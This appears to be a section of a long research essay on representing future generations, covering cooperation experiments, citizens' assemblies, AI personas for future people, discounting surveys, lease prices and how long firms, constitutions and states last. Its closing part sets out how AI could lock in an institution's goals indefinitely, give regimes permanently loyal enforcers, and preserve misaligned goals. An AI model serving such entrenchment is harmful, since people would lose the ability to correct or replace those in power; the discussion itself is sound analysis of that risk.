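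Kuo and colleagues also ran their own survey experiment in Taiwan, with 950 valid responses. Half the respondents answered questions that led them to imagine life as members of a future generation. This raised by 11% the probability that they would choose a carbon tax over a scheme without one, but the choice did not cost them anything.

A simpler reminder of future generations may also help. *When money is not enough* (2026) reports two experiments with more than 1,000 people each, in which players were more likely to preserve a shared resource if they knew their choices would affect a future generation. Moderate payments alone had no such effect, but combining them with the reminder worked best.

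Saijo's proposal also led to the first practical use of Future Design, in the town of Yahaba, and Ramakrishnan reports in *The promise of future design* that it is spreading in many parts of Japan. In early projects, organisers had one group of residents speak for the present and another for an imaginary future generation, then asked the two to agree on a plan. Kuo and colleagues describe work on municipal water systems in which imaginary future residents produced very different visions for 2050. They also cite a large survey in which taking a future perspective made people more willing to accept higher water rates.

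Water rates are a good test because residents have to pay them, but they are also an unusually easy case. Everyone can agree that people in 2050 will want working pipes, and no neighbouring town gains an advantage by neglecting its own.

### Which successors people will help

People are more generous to successors from their own group. Imada, Inoue and colleagues showed this in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) with a one-person version of Kamijo's game. They first sorted about 1,400 people into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and even this trivial division affected how people treated their successors. They then asked about 1,800 people in Japan to imagine playing for successors who were Japanese, Chinese or of unknown nationality.

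| Who the successors were | Sustainable choices, painting groups | Sustainable choices, Japan and China |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own group | 58% | 54% |
| Unknown | 49% | 42% |
| The other group | 41% | 27% |

The results for Japan and China came from hypothetical choices and might differ if real money were involved. Still, a representative who appeals on behalf of "future generations" may be asking for more than people are willing to give if they picture future generations in a rival country.

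People also help successors who might be themselves. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (2021), Chang, Kristensen and colleagues gave players a 50% chance of inheriting the resource they left behind. The chance made players more cooperative, except when they also heard a recording of people chatting. AI that greatly extended life could have a similar effect, but decision-makers might then care only about their own future, as in MacAskill's example of Stalin.

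In *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability* (2025), Halali and Perez offered players in a shared-resource game a costly way to bind later generations to keep cooperating, and found widespread support for it. Binding is sensible in this game because each generation that keeps the rule protects the ones after it. Outside the laboratory, however, Jefferson's objection applies, because a generation that can bind its successors to save a resource might also bind them to its religion or its rulers.

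### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly, such as the futures assemblies that John and MacAskill propose, gives ordinary people a real policy to discuss and much more than ten minutes to discuss it.

There is encouraging but limited evidence that deliberation lengthens people's time horizons. In an assembly on long-term plans for the Satakunta region of Finland, discussion made members more willing to consider the perspectives of future generations. An added exercise in mental time travel made only a modest difference. Members also showed some signs of becoming more willing to make sacrifices, but not over flood protection, where the interests of present and future residents conflicted. This fits Setälä's prediction that discussion corrects ignorance about the future more easily than unwillingness to make sacrifices for it.

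Even when members change their minds, the change can be hard to interpret. In 2017 a panel of South Koreans deliberated on whether to finish two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori, and in the end about 60% favored finishing them. Supporters could say this spared later generations carbon emissions, and opponents could say it left them nuclear waste, so the vote alone doesn't show whether members gave the future more weight.

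Assemblies on AI have the same difficulty. In Britain, a small People's Panel on AI followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and made recommendations. In 2024, 60 randomly selected residents of Belgium spent three weekends preparing advice on AI during the country's presidency of the Council of the EU. Both panels showed that people without technical training can form reasoned views on AI policy. But their organisers did not set out to measure whether members would accept a loss now, such as slower growth or a longer wait for a cure, to benefit people born in 2100. A better test would put that choice to members before and after they deliberate, and to a similar group that does not deliberate.

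Some researchers want to connect public deliberation directly to powerful AI systems. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya, Turan and colleagues suggest that both institutions and AI should follow "the will of humanity", which they define as every person's considered preferences about all possible futures. They represent it as a matrix with one row per human. People not yet born have no row, so even if the system worked well, their interests would count only as far as living people care about them.

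### AI systems as spokesmen for future people

An AI system could perhaps stand in for future generations. Maruyama's *The Transformation of Environmental Ethics through Generative AI* describes a project to test this, in which a generative AI system plays the future generation in Future Design, using scientific evidence and emotionally resonant replies. The hope is to reach far more people than workshops with human role-players can.

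In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Konstantin Scheuermann and Angela Aristidou distinguish an AI system's right to speak from a right to decide. A system that can only speak acts as a consultant, while one that can also vote is something like a board member. They see promise in both but warn that giving AI a vote raises hard questions about moral and legal responsibility. A voice without a vote is much easier to defend. As *Acting on the Voicelessness Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* points out, showing that a group cannot speak for itself does not settle how much weight its interests should get, and neither does having an AI speak eloquently for it.

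The best trial so far had discouraging results. For *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave American parents one of three kinds of text about the climate in 2050: a factual report, a letter that an AI system had written as a stranger living in 2050, or a letter in the voice of their own child. The 1,654 parents in the main analysis had read about both a good future and a bad one.

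Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to charity. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's, and both letters made the good future seem less likely. Fewer parents finished the letters than the report, and those who did may have been unusually interested, which would normally make the letters look more effective. The lack of a detectable effect on policy support or giving is therefore fairly convincing. But a single letter is a weak form of representation, because it cannot answer questions or object to a proposal.

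AI may be more useful for prompting discussion than for standing in for absent people. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a three-day assembly of undergraduates who used AI personas to represent people who weren't there. The personas helped make their viewpoints more concrete. Presenting the tool as a way to start new discussions seemed more likely to work than presenting it as a substitute for a person or community.

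The main objection to using an AI as a spokesman for future people is that its answers reflect its training data or its maker's views. A system that speaks as someone from 2150 is extrapolating from what past and present people have written, and its maker then trains it further to give answers the maker approves of. On AI policy, the maker has a direct conflict of interest, because a developer that wants to move fast could, in good faith, train the system to portray a citizen of 2150 who approves of fast development.

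Human role-players have the same weakness to some extent, since a student from Kochi also has a present-day perspective. But students differ, so some of their mistakes will cancel out, whereas a single model used in a thousand meetings would repeat the same mistake in each. Organisers could use models from several makers and publish the instructions they give the models. This would help with the makers' biases, but less with problems from the training data, because the models learn from much of the same text.

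AI that represents living people is easier to check than AI that represents future people. On the platform that *Habermolt* (2026) describes, an AI agent interviews a user and then deliberates in the user's absence, and the user can inspect and correct what it produces. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built AI agents from the Shin-Kori panel and compared them with the real members at each stage. It examined whether the agents appeared to deliberate, whether their views matched the population's, and whether they changed position because of each other, and found that success on one measure did not guarantee success on the others. A convincing debate between simulated citizens could therefore still misrepresent the real ones. The comparison was possible because the panel had filled in surveys, which people who are not yet born cannot do.

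*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) warns that AI may predict some groups' preferences less accurately than others'. Nobody can measure the error for people not yet born. An AI representative, like a human one, can therefore speak more reliably about which decisions are irreversible than about what later people will want.

### From the laboratory to AI governance

The lesson most likely to carry over is that a rule must bind everybody who could break it. If a single system could do irreversible harm, one developer that ignored an agreement to wait could cause that harm even if all the others complied, much as one greedy player can empty the pool. If voters in one country restrained their own companies while foreign companies carried on, the result would resemble Hauser's partial vote. Bayle's results suggest that even leaders who care about the future may race because they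 expect others to. If so, reliable checks on what rivals are doing could achieve more than further appeals to conscience.

The games leave out the competitive pressure of a race, though. In Hauser's game, a player who takes ten units keeps them whatever the others do. But a developer that waits while a rival goes ahead may lose customers and its best staff, and a state that waits may fear for its security. Restraint usually failed under free choice even without this pressure, so voluntary restraint among AI developers should be harder still. Transformative AI might also offer its owner lasting power over everyone else, which the pool of money in these games does not.

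The stakes were also small. People who give up a dollar for strangers may not give up a fortune or a possible cure, and voting worked less well when Hauser and colleagues made restraint even a few cents more expensive. The future generation was usually just the next group of players, who also wanted more money, so a person representing them did not have to guess at unfamiliar values.

Players also knew exactly how much they could safely take, whereas AI developers don't know where the limit is. Several developers could each sincerely believe they are below it until one exceeds it.

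## Surveys of how much the public values the distant future

Unlike most experimenters, survey researchers can ask about people who will live 100 or even 1,000 years from now, but respondents lose nothing by giving a generous answer. Some researchers try to address this problem by making people choose between saving lives now and saving lives later.

### Lives now against lives later

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports a telephone survey of more than 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. In a typical question, the government could afford only one of two equally expensive pollution programmes. One would save 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. The interviewer then changed the number of lives saved later and asked again. By varying the numbers between households, the researchers could estimate how many later lives the median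 respondent counted as equal to one life today.

| Years until the lives are saved | Later lives equal to one life today | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | about 45 | 3.8% |

By comparison, the Green Book's pure time preference of 0.5% would make one life today equal to only about 1.6 lives in a century.

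Most of the discounting occurs in the early years. The median respondent wanted more than twice as many lives saved to accept a five-year delay, but extending the delay from 25 to 50 years less than doubled the number. People seem to distinguish more sharply between the present and the future than between two future dates, although part of the pattern may come from comparing different samples. The figure of 45, for example, comes from a sample of 442 people in Maryland.

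Responses also varied widely around the median. While 47% preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 a century from now, about 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives. If another 4% of respondents had preferred saving the 100 people today, the median would have risen from 45 to over 70.

Many people who always chose the present gave reasons that have little to do with how much future lives matter. In the Washington area, 31% of them said technological progress would provide other ways to save people later, and 15% said the future is uncertain. Both reasons are forecasts, and the first disputes the premise of the question. Another 32% said one should live day by day, which is closer to real short-termism. Cropper and colleagues admit that people who counted on technology may not have answered the intended question.

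### How the wording changes the answer

Shane Frederick, who studies how people make decisions, suspected that such results came largely from how the questions were asked. In a study published in 2003, he put several versions to 401 people, and the answers to many versions showed no preference for present generations over future ones. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one version, in which people chose between a programme that would save 300 lives in their own generation and one that would save 100 lives in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Of those given this choice, 80% preferred the equal split.

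Graham and colleagues then asked a similar question in a representative survey of nearly 10,000 British adults. The question described three health policies that would each save six million lives, spread differently over three generations. The table also shows how much someone with the median values from the American survey would value each policy, assuming generations are 25 years apart.

| Lives saved in own, children's and grandchildren's generations | Worth at the American median, in present lives | Share who chose it |
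|---|---|---|
| 3 million, 2 million, 1 million | 3.4 million | 13% |
| 2 million, 2 million, 2 million | 2.5 million | 54% |
| None, 3 million, 3 million | 0.8 million | 26% |

Someone with the median American values would choose the first policy, but hardly anyone in Britain did. Twice as many people chose the policy that would save nobody in their own generation.

Graham and colleagues worried that the equal split had attracted people simply because it looked fair, so they replaced it with a policy that saved one, two and three million lives. Support for favouring one's own generation rose, but only to 23%, and it was around 30% when the question was about preventing floods instead of deaths. The replacement policy drew 51%, almost as much as the equal split had, though it treated the respondent's own generation much worse. Some people may have chosen whichever option looked like a compromise.

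The American interviewers asked about anonymous people living at a particular date, while the British ones mentioned "your children's generation", which makes respondents think of people they love. This probably explains some of the difference in the answers. It also means we can learn little from the British answers about concern for people born in 2150, none of whom will be the respondents' grandchildren.

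The two teams drew nearly opposite policy conclusions. Cropper and colleagues found their results reassuring because the US Office of Management and Budget already wanted agencies to discount future lives at the same rate as costs, and the public seemed to agree. Graham and colleagues questioned whether standard discounting reflects what people value at all. Each conclusion is reasonable if that team asked the right question, but we can't tell from the answers which question is right.

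This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a discount rate, or a representative's mandate, on "what the public wants". A commissioner who favours long-term spending and a finance minister who opposes it could each pay for an honest poll and get the result they hoped for. Surveys are more useful for showing how answers change when researchers alter one detail of a question.

### How far ahead people say they care

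Some researchers ask people directly about moral beliefs such as longtermism, which they define as the view that protecting humanity's long-term future should be a key moral priority today. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) report that roughly 25% of Americans score high on a scale of longtermist beliefs and show strong concern for both near and distant generations. That is a large minority for a view many people have never heard of by name, but its size depends on the cutoff researchers choose for a high score.

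Kyle Fiore Law and Stylianos Syropoulos reported two newer online surveys, with 1,000 American adults in total, in The Conversation (2026). Respondents saw a list of the present generation and the next 50, each lasting 25 years, and were asked how many belonged in their "moral circle". The average answer was about 28 generations, or 700 years. Respondents thought society should consider people about 16 generations ahead when making decisions, and elected officials about 17.

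These horizons are much longer than the two to five years that politicians usually plan for, but the exact numbers are not very reliable. An average of 28 is close to the middle of a list of 50, so a list that stopped at ten would have produced a very different figure. The average also may not reflect any respondent's view, since it would still have been 28 if half had chosen all 50 generations and half had chosen six. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* describes a few informal interviews in which people felt closer to the world in 100 years than in 500, because they could imagine grandchildren being alive, but felt no difference between 500 years and 5,000.

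People can also include someone in their moral circle but give them very little weight. A person could sincerely say that suffering in the year 2700 matters and still prefer saving one life today to saving 45 a century from now.

The more useful finding may be that people appear to underestimate each other's concern for the future. A separate group guessed that the average American's moral concern ended after about 21 generations, 175 years too soon, and that the average American wanted policy to look only about 13 generations ahead. Law and Syropoulos suggest that people who wrongly think their concern is unusual may keep quiet about it. This would resemble the distrust among players in the experiments by Bayle and colleagues. However, people often describe themselves as more caring than they are, which may explain some of the apparent misjudgement. If so, the guesses about other people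 would be nearer the truth.

### Support for laws and representatives

In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter report asking over 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world, and over 1,000 American lay adults, how much the law protects various groups and how much it should. Both samples thought the law should protect people in the far future two and a half to three times as much as they believed it does, which is about as much as they believed it protects people living now. Liberals and conservatives gave broadly similar answers.

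Of the academics, 74.5% also agreed that the law has feasible and predictable ways to influence the future at least 100 years from now, and 40.9% agreed that it does for the future at least 1,000 years from now. Their informed opinion is weaker evidence than a record of laws that had worked for a century would be.

Similar attitudes exist beyond the English-speaking world. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) reports on 2,938 lay people in ten countries, including Japan, Chile and South Africa. They widely supported more legal protection for future people, and legal standing (the right to have a case heard in court) for at least some of them. In some lawmaking scenarios, they put future people's interests ahead of present people's.

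Martínez and Winter overstate the earlier results when they describe them as evidence of a "democratic mandate". Respondents rated each group's protection on a scale from 0 to 100, and they could raise the score for future people without lowering anyone else's. A legislature might have to block a factory or raise a tax to protect people in 2150. The surveys do make it hard to argue that voters would find legal protection for future people too strange to accept.

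People also like some kinds of representation more than others. Fairbrother (2024), in *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, asked people in Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States about ten possible institutions. A publicly funded council of experts came first in every country except the United States, where it came fourth. Other popular ideas were:

- seats in parliament reserved for members under 35
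- a rule that legislators must debate a law's consequences for future generations before passing it
- a right to sue the government on future generations' behalf.

The expert council was the public's favourite, but it resembles the research institutes that John and MacAskill propose, so it is among the bodies that Riedel thought interest groups would capture. Two proposals were unpopular everywhere: lowering the voting age to 15, and making future generations pay for programmes that mainly benefit them. People may have thought the second proposal unfair, or they may dislike public debt, although it was the only proposal designed to avoid a sacrifice by people alive today.

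Fairbrother also told some respondents that representing future generations would probably mean paying more now, which had no detectable effect on support. Respondents may not have really weighed the cost, though, because the warning was a single sentence that named no amount. People who trusted existing institutions were more supportive, which is awkward for reformers because distrust of government is one reason to want a new watchdog.

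### What polls about AI can show

Opinion on AI is harder to interpret because slowing it down could help both people alive today and those born later. Even in Bostrom's model, people who care only about their own lives sometimes do best to wait years for advanced AI. A person who tells a pollster that companies should pause advanced AI may be thinking of people in 2150, their own survival, or their job. Answers to questions about human extinction are ambiguous too, since the respondents might be among the dead. Adding "and your children" to the question extends the time horizon only to about the end of the century.

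A pollster could separate these motives by telling half the respondents that a pause reduces the risk of a catastrophe within 20 years, and the other half that it reduces the risk of one after 2150. Both groups would also hear that the pause delays new medical treatments. If support were nearly as high in the second group, that would be good evidence of concern for people not yet born. If it were much lower, politicians could still claim that the public backed a pause, but not that it did so for the sake of future generations.

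Martínez and Winter asked legal academics about the law's ability to influence the long-term future, including in relation to particular dangers. The academics gave similar answers when the question concerned risks from AI. Their answers don't show what anyone would give up for the law to have that influence.

A poll in Wales in November 2026 approached long-term concern through an issue people can already see, AI data centres. Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, commissioned it from the polling company Beaufort Research. His job is to act as a guardian for people not yet born, and he published the results while calling for a pause on approving new centres. Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that 66% of people in Wales were concerned about the centres' effect on natural resources such as water and energy (29%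 very concerned and 37% fairly concerned).

Questions about a present issue have the advantage that people know what a water shortage is and need not imagine the year 2150. But a resident can worry about water and energy without thinking beyond next year's bills. People also easily mix present and future concerns, and a single percentage cannot separate them. Elin, a 14-year-old pupil who questioned Walker, asked both whether Newport could protect its clean water and whether it could keep its ecosystems healthy in the future. The poll also measured concern about data centres as buildings that consume resources. Someone could be very concerned about that and have no view on lock-in, or welcome the centres and be very afraid of what companies will train in them.

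### From stated concern to taxes and votes

In *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020) looked for the point at which concern for future people weakens. In 2019 they asked about 4,700 people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they cared about the quality of life of people not yet born. Most respondents in every country chose at least 5, ranging from 54% in South Korea to 95% in China. Most also chose at least 5 when asked whether they would accept a lower standard of living so that later people could have better lives.

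The researchers then asked about policies to reduce global warming or the national debt, and told a random subset of respondents that the policy would raise taxes. On the same scale, this lowered support by about 1.1 points in Spain, 0.9 in Sweden, 0.7 in South Korea and 0.25 in China. These drops are modest, but the taxes were hypothetical.

Selfishness is only one possible explanation. People who trusted major institutions were more likely to support the policies, and trust mattered about as much as concern for future generations. A voter who cares about people in 2100 has little reason to pay a tax if the government will probably waste it. Fairbrother and colleagues think such doubts may matter more than a lack of concern. But in their experiment, people who had heard a question about taxes later expressed less confidence that government policies in general would help. Some people may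 therefore say they doubt a policy will work because that sounds more respectable than saying they don't want to pay for it.

They also found that people were more willing to make sacrifices for future generations if they expected those generations to be better off than themselves. This reverses the reasoning in the Green Book, which treats later people's greater wealth as a reason for discounting. The most likely explanation is that optimists also tend to trust institutions and expect their sacrifices to achieve something. If the same holds for AI, it strengthens the concern in *The Paradox of Doom* that warnings of disaster could backfire.

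Elections are a poor way to find out how much people would actually pay to benefit the distant future. Voters choose between parties on dozens of issues at once, and perhaps no party offers the long-term policy they want. Donation experiments, such as the one by Powdthavee and colleagues, are more direct but involve only small sums. Property prices provide evidence of much larger payments for benefits more than a century away, although buyers can sell those benefits to someone else.

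## How long firms, states and other institutions last

Many institutions don't last as long as the people who run them. This is one reason to doubt the common assumption that institutions look further ahead than individuals because they last longer. Property prices are another, since private buyers pay for benefits that begin after they and their children will be dead.

### What buyers pay for the years after a lease ends

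Homes in England and Wales, and in Singapore, are sold either as freeholds, which the owner keeps for ever, or as leaseholds, which run for a fixed term, often between 99 and 999 years. When a lease runs out, the home goes back to the freeholder. The difference in price between a freehold flat and an otherwise identical flat with a 100-year lease is therefore what buyers will pay today for the use of the flat after those 100 years.

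Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel measured this difference in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2014), using home sales in both places and adjusting for location and property type. A 100-year lease sold for 10–15% less than a freehold, and a lease of 125 to 150 years for 5–8% less. Leases of more than 700 years sold for the same price as freeholds.

In their simplest model, the difference as a share of the freehold price is

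e<sup>−(*r* − *g*)*T*</sup>

Here *r* is the buyers' discount rate, *g* is the yearly growth of rents and *T* is the length of the lease. A difference of 12.5% at 100 years implies that *r* − *g* is about 2.1%. Rents grow by about 0.5% a year after inflation, so *r* is about 2.6%. If buyers instead used 6.5%, a cautious figure for the usual return on housing, the difference would be about 1% even with rents growing by 2% a year. On a £300,000 flat, buyers would then pay about £3,300 for the years after the first century, rather than the £37,500 they appear to pay.

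Officials have been much less sure what discount rate to use. When Giglio and colleagues wrote, the US Office of Management and Budget recommended anything from 1% to 7% for rules that affect later generations. A benefit 100 years away counts for about 300 times as much at 1% as at 7%, so an agency could justify almost any answer. Home buyers seem to look about as far ahead as governments do. Their 2.6% rate gives a benefit 100 years away almost exactly the same weight as Freeman and Groom's schedule for British public projects, and somewhat more than the 3% rate US agencies returned to in 2025.

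The evidence has recently become weaker, however. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British part of the study with public records. They found the same basic pattern, but it vanished when they compared homes in the same building or controlled for each lease's original length. Shorter leases may therefore be cheaper partly because of the buildings they are in. Giglio and colleagues had argued against this explanation because homes on short and long leases rented for the same amount. Older sales also suggest that buyers discount the distant future more heavily. *The Time Value of Housing* (2017) puts *r* − *g* at around 3% for a horizon of 100 years, which would make everything after the first century worth about 5% of a freehold's price.

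Even 5% is a lot to pay for something nobody involved will live to use, and buyers probably pay it because of resale. Someone who buys a 100-year lease and sells it 20 years later will be selling an 80-year lease, and will get less for it than for a freehold. The next buyer has the same concern, so each owner has a selfish reason to care about a date beyond their own death, much as each of Tyler John's futures assemblies would have a reason to satisfy the next. But this only works for benefits that somebody can own and sell. Nobody can sell a share in the absence of a permanent dictatorship in 2150, so people have no such financial reason to prevent lock-in or extinction. Those who hope institutions will supply a reason need those institutions to last.

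### The chance of lasting 50 years

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a standard financial database, and as dead when it stopped. Thousands of companies were still alive in 2009. Leaving these out gives a half-life of seven years, which understates how long companies last. Methods that include them give half-lives of 10 to 12 years.

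With a half-life of ten years, half of a group of companies will remain after ten years, a quarter after 20 and about 3% after 50. A 35-year-old in a rich country has roughly an even chance of living another 50 years. An engineer of that age who joins a newly listed AI developer is therefore about 16 times as likely to be alive in 50 years as the company is to still be reporting sales.

Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these companies' deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8%. If we count every merged company as a survivor, the chance of lasting 50 years rises to roughly 15%. But an acquisition can end a company's promise to later generations just as a bankruptcy can, because the buyer may have no interest in keeping the promise.

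Leading AI developers might last longer than average, since companies that were larger when they entered the database tended to survive longer. New companies also seem to survive better than they once did. *On the Mortality of Companies* reports that those that started after 1994 died off more slowly than those that started between 1947 and 1954. Age by itself made little difference, so a company listed for 40 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten.

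A few companies last for centuries. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi began in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. If every company faced the risk that Daepp and colleagues found for listed North American companies, about 4,500 out of 100 million would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Some firms in Japan and Europe are far older than that, so they must face lower risks.

Constitutions last somewhat longer. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) uses the dates of 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789 to estimate how long they last, again allowing for those still in force. It estimates that half end by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years. A typical constitution lasted 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa.

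States are much more durable than their constitutions. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2007, under governments that stayed authoritarian throughout. *The vulnerability of aging states*, by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues, applies survival analysis to 324 premodern states from five millennia. It finds that the risk of a state ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, so some states lasted for millennia. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* gives a median life of around 200 years for premodern societies. If the risk were constant, 84% of them would survive their first 50 years. The true figure for a young state should be higher, because its risk starts low. However, the sample may be missing many states that collapsed early, because historians are more likely to know about those that lasted.

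International organisations have a more mixed record. Of 561 that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015, half of them within 20 years of their founding. The risk varied greatly with events. In the 1980s, 5% of existing organisations disappeared, and 29% did in the 1940s. At the 1980s rate, 77% would survive five decades, compared with 18% at the 1940s rate.

| | How quickly they end | Chance of lasting 50 years |
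|---|---|---|
| Listed North American company | Half gone after about 10 years | About 3% |
| National constitution | Half gone after 18 years | 19% |
| International organisation | 5% to 29% gone per decade | 18% to 77% |
| Person aged 35 in a rich country | | About 50% |
| Premodern state | Half gone after about 200 years | At least 84% |

States and some international organisations outlive people. Most constitutions do not, and listed companies, the closest of these to the organisations that build AI, usually fall far short of a human lifetime.

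Among international organisations, technical and scientific bodies with members from all over the world have lasted best. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, both survived two world wars. Security organisations tended to end without a successor. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that large organisations die at considerably lower rates than small ones, though it lists 21 major ones that governments have dissolved since 1815. A world body that set technical standards for AI would belong to the type that has lasted best. One that policed a treaty on superintelligence would resemble the security organisations in many ways, and it would be most at risk during a conflict between great powers, when the need for it would be greatest.

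A long life also doesn't give an institution a long time horizon, because people make its decisions. A minister in a 300-year-old state may expect to hold the job for two years. As with Olson's rulers, the minister's patience depends more on that expected tenure than on how long the state will last.

### Surviving with different aims

None of these studies measured whether the institutions that survived still had their original aims. There is some reason to think that changing their aims helped institutions survive.

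Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer if they are easy to amend. A constitution that was fairly easy to change had a 70% chance of reaching the age of 50, compared with 13% for one that was fairly hard to change. They argue that the main threat to a constitution is a president or prime minister who wants more power than it allows. Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from standing again, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia faced the same restriction but amended their constitutions and ran again. Those three constitutions count as survivors, even though they no longer limited a president to one term.

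International organisations have survived in similar ways. The commission that controlled shipping on the Danube survived the First World War, but the victors expelled Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from it. Other organisations continue to exist while doing almost nothing. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities only in 2012. Something similar seems true of whole societies. According to the University of Exeter's announcement of Scheffer's study, some past societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but they "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

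A commitment is therefore less likely to last than the institution that made it. Suppose an organisation has an even chance of lasting 50 years, changes its leader every eight years, and has a 90% chance of keeping its aims through each change. If it lasts, its aims have a 53% chance of surviving all six changes, so the chance that both the organisation and its aims survive is about 27%. Nobody has measured the 90%, and the true figure could easily be lower in a company under pressure from investors.

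Later generations may benefit when an institution changes its aims. People in 2150 would probably prefer an institution that had learned something since 2026. But an AI developer that asks the public to trust its mission is asking them to trust that the mission will stay roughly the same, and the developer's survival alone would be weak evidence of that.

### The Catholic Church

The Catholic Church, which has lasted for nearly 2,000 years, is an exception to all these figures. Leo XIV is its 267th pope, so the average reign has been between seven and eight years. The Church survives such frequent turnover partly because the succession is clear. Popes appoint cardinals, and the cardinals elect the next pope. Priests in most of the Church may not marry, so few of them have heirs who might claim an office or its property. New members also spend many years learning the institution's purpose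 before they have any power in it.

A rough rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott treats the present as a random moment in a thing's lifetime. By this rule, an institution that has lasted 2,000 years, such as the Church, has about a 98% chance of lasting another 50. This slightly overestimates the Church's chances, because people pick it as an example only after seeing that it has lasted. Many other religious bodies began at about the same time and have left almost no trace.

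The Church also draws on what it taught long ago. After his election in 2025, Leo XIV said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution in an 1891 encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. His own first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Few other institutions could respond to an economic upheaval by drawing on what they said about another one 135 years earlier and still present it as current teaching.

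The Catholic Church has lasted longer than any AI developer and nearly every state, and it has some advantages in speaking for people not yet born. It has far more practice than any company at passing on a purpose to people who never met the founders. No voter or investor can remove the pope for taking a long view, and the Church does not sell AI systems.

But an institution's long life does not give it a mandate to speak for future people. Only about one person in six is Catholic today, and nobody knows what the share will be in 2150. People born then into another faith, or none, might object strongly to Catholic teaching on contraception or on how people may have children. They could no more dismiss the pope as their spokesman than they could dismiss a government-appointed commissioner. The Church has also changed its teaching on matters it once considered settled. Medieval councils condemned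 lending at interest, which the Church now accepts. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone should be free to choose a religion, and in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a right. Catholics can reply that the core of the faith stayed the same. Even so, a guardian with Pius IX's views and a veto over legislation could have blocked freedoms that the Church now defends.

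The Church's age is a good reason to listen to it on how to keep an institution going, but only a weak reason to let it represent future generations. An argument in the encyclical for leaving people in control of their own future should carry the same weight as if a new charity had made it.

### How AI could hold an institution to its goals

The Church's rules and practices have changed because each generation of clergy had to interpret what it inherited. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI as capable as people could remove this source of change. An institution could then pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. For a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a hazard rate of about 0.00007% a year. A listed company's is nearly 7%, about 100,000 times higher.

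The argument works by going through the things that end institutions or change their aims, and asking whether AI could deal with each.

1. Founders leave a short text, and their successors disagree about what it means. With advanced AI, the founders could instead train a system on everything they had said and decided. Later officials could ask the system how the founders' goals apply to a case they never thought of.
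2. Memories fade and records decay. Digital files can be copied exactly, and error-correcting codes can repair small faults before they build up. Suppose there are ten copies in different places, and each has a 1% chance of destruction in any year. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion.
3. Officials and soldiers have aims of their own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, and argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI.
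4. Small changes add up over time. Regular checks against the stored original would catch them.
5. Rivals and disasters destroy institutions from outside. The scattered copies could survive most natural disasters, but only a single world power would be free of rivals.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely, and that the constitution of a world government could last an extremely long time. People who want to protect later generations could use such a commitment to guarantee that citizens can always replace their government, but others could use one to keep a particular family in power.

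The most immediate doubt is whether anyone can carry out the first step, because developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system exactly the goals they intend. If the system's goals differed slightly from what its founders intended, the other steps would preserve the error and might lock in goals that nobody had chosen.

Another doubt is whether an AI system could handle new situations. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. The world of 2340 could be as unfamiliar to an AI system from 2040 as today's world would be to that constitution's drafters. If the institution lets the system learn about the new world, what it learns may change how it interprets its goals. If not, the system may apply them in ways that make no sense. The institution could brief a fresh copy of the original on each case and delete the copy afterwards. This would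 greatly reduce drift because changes would not build up, but whoever prepared the briefings would have great influence over the answers.

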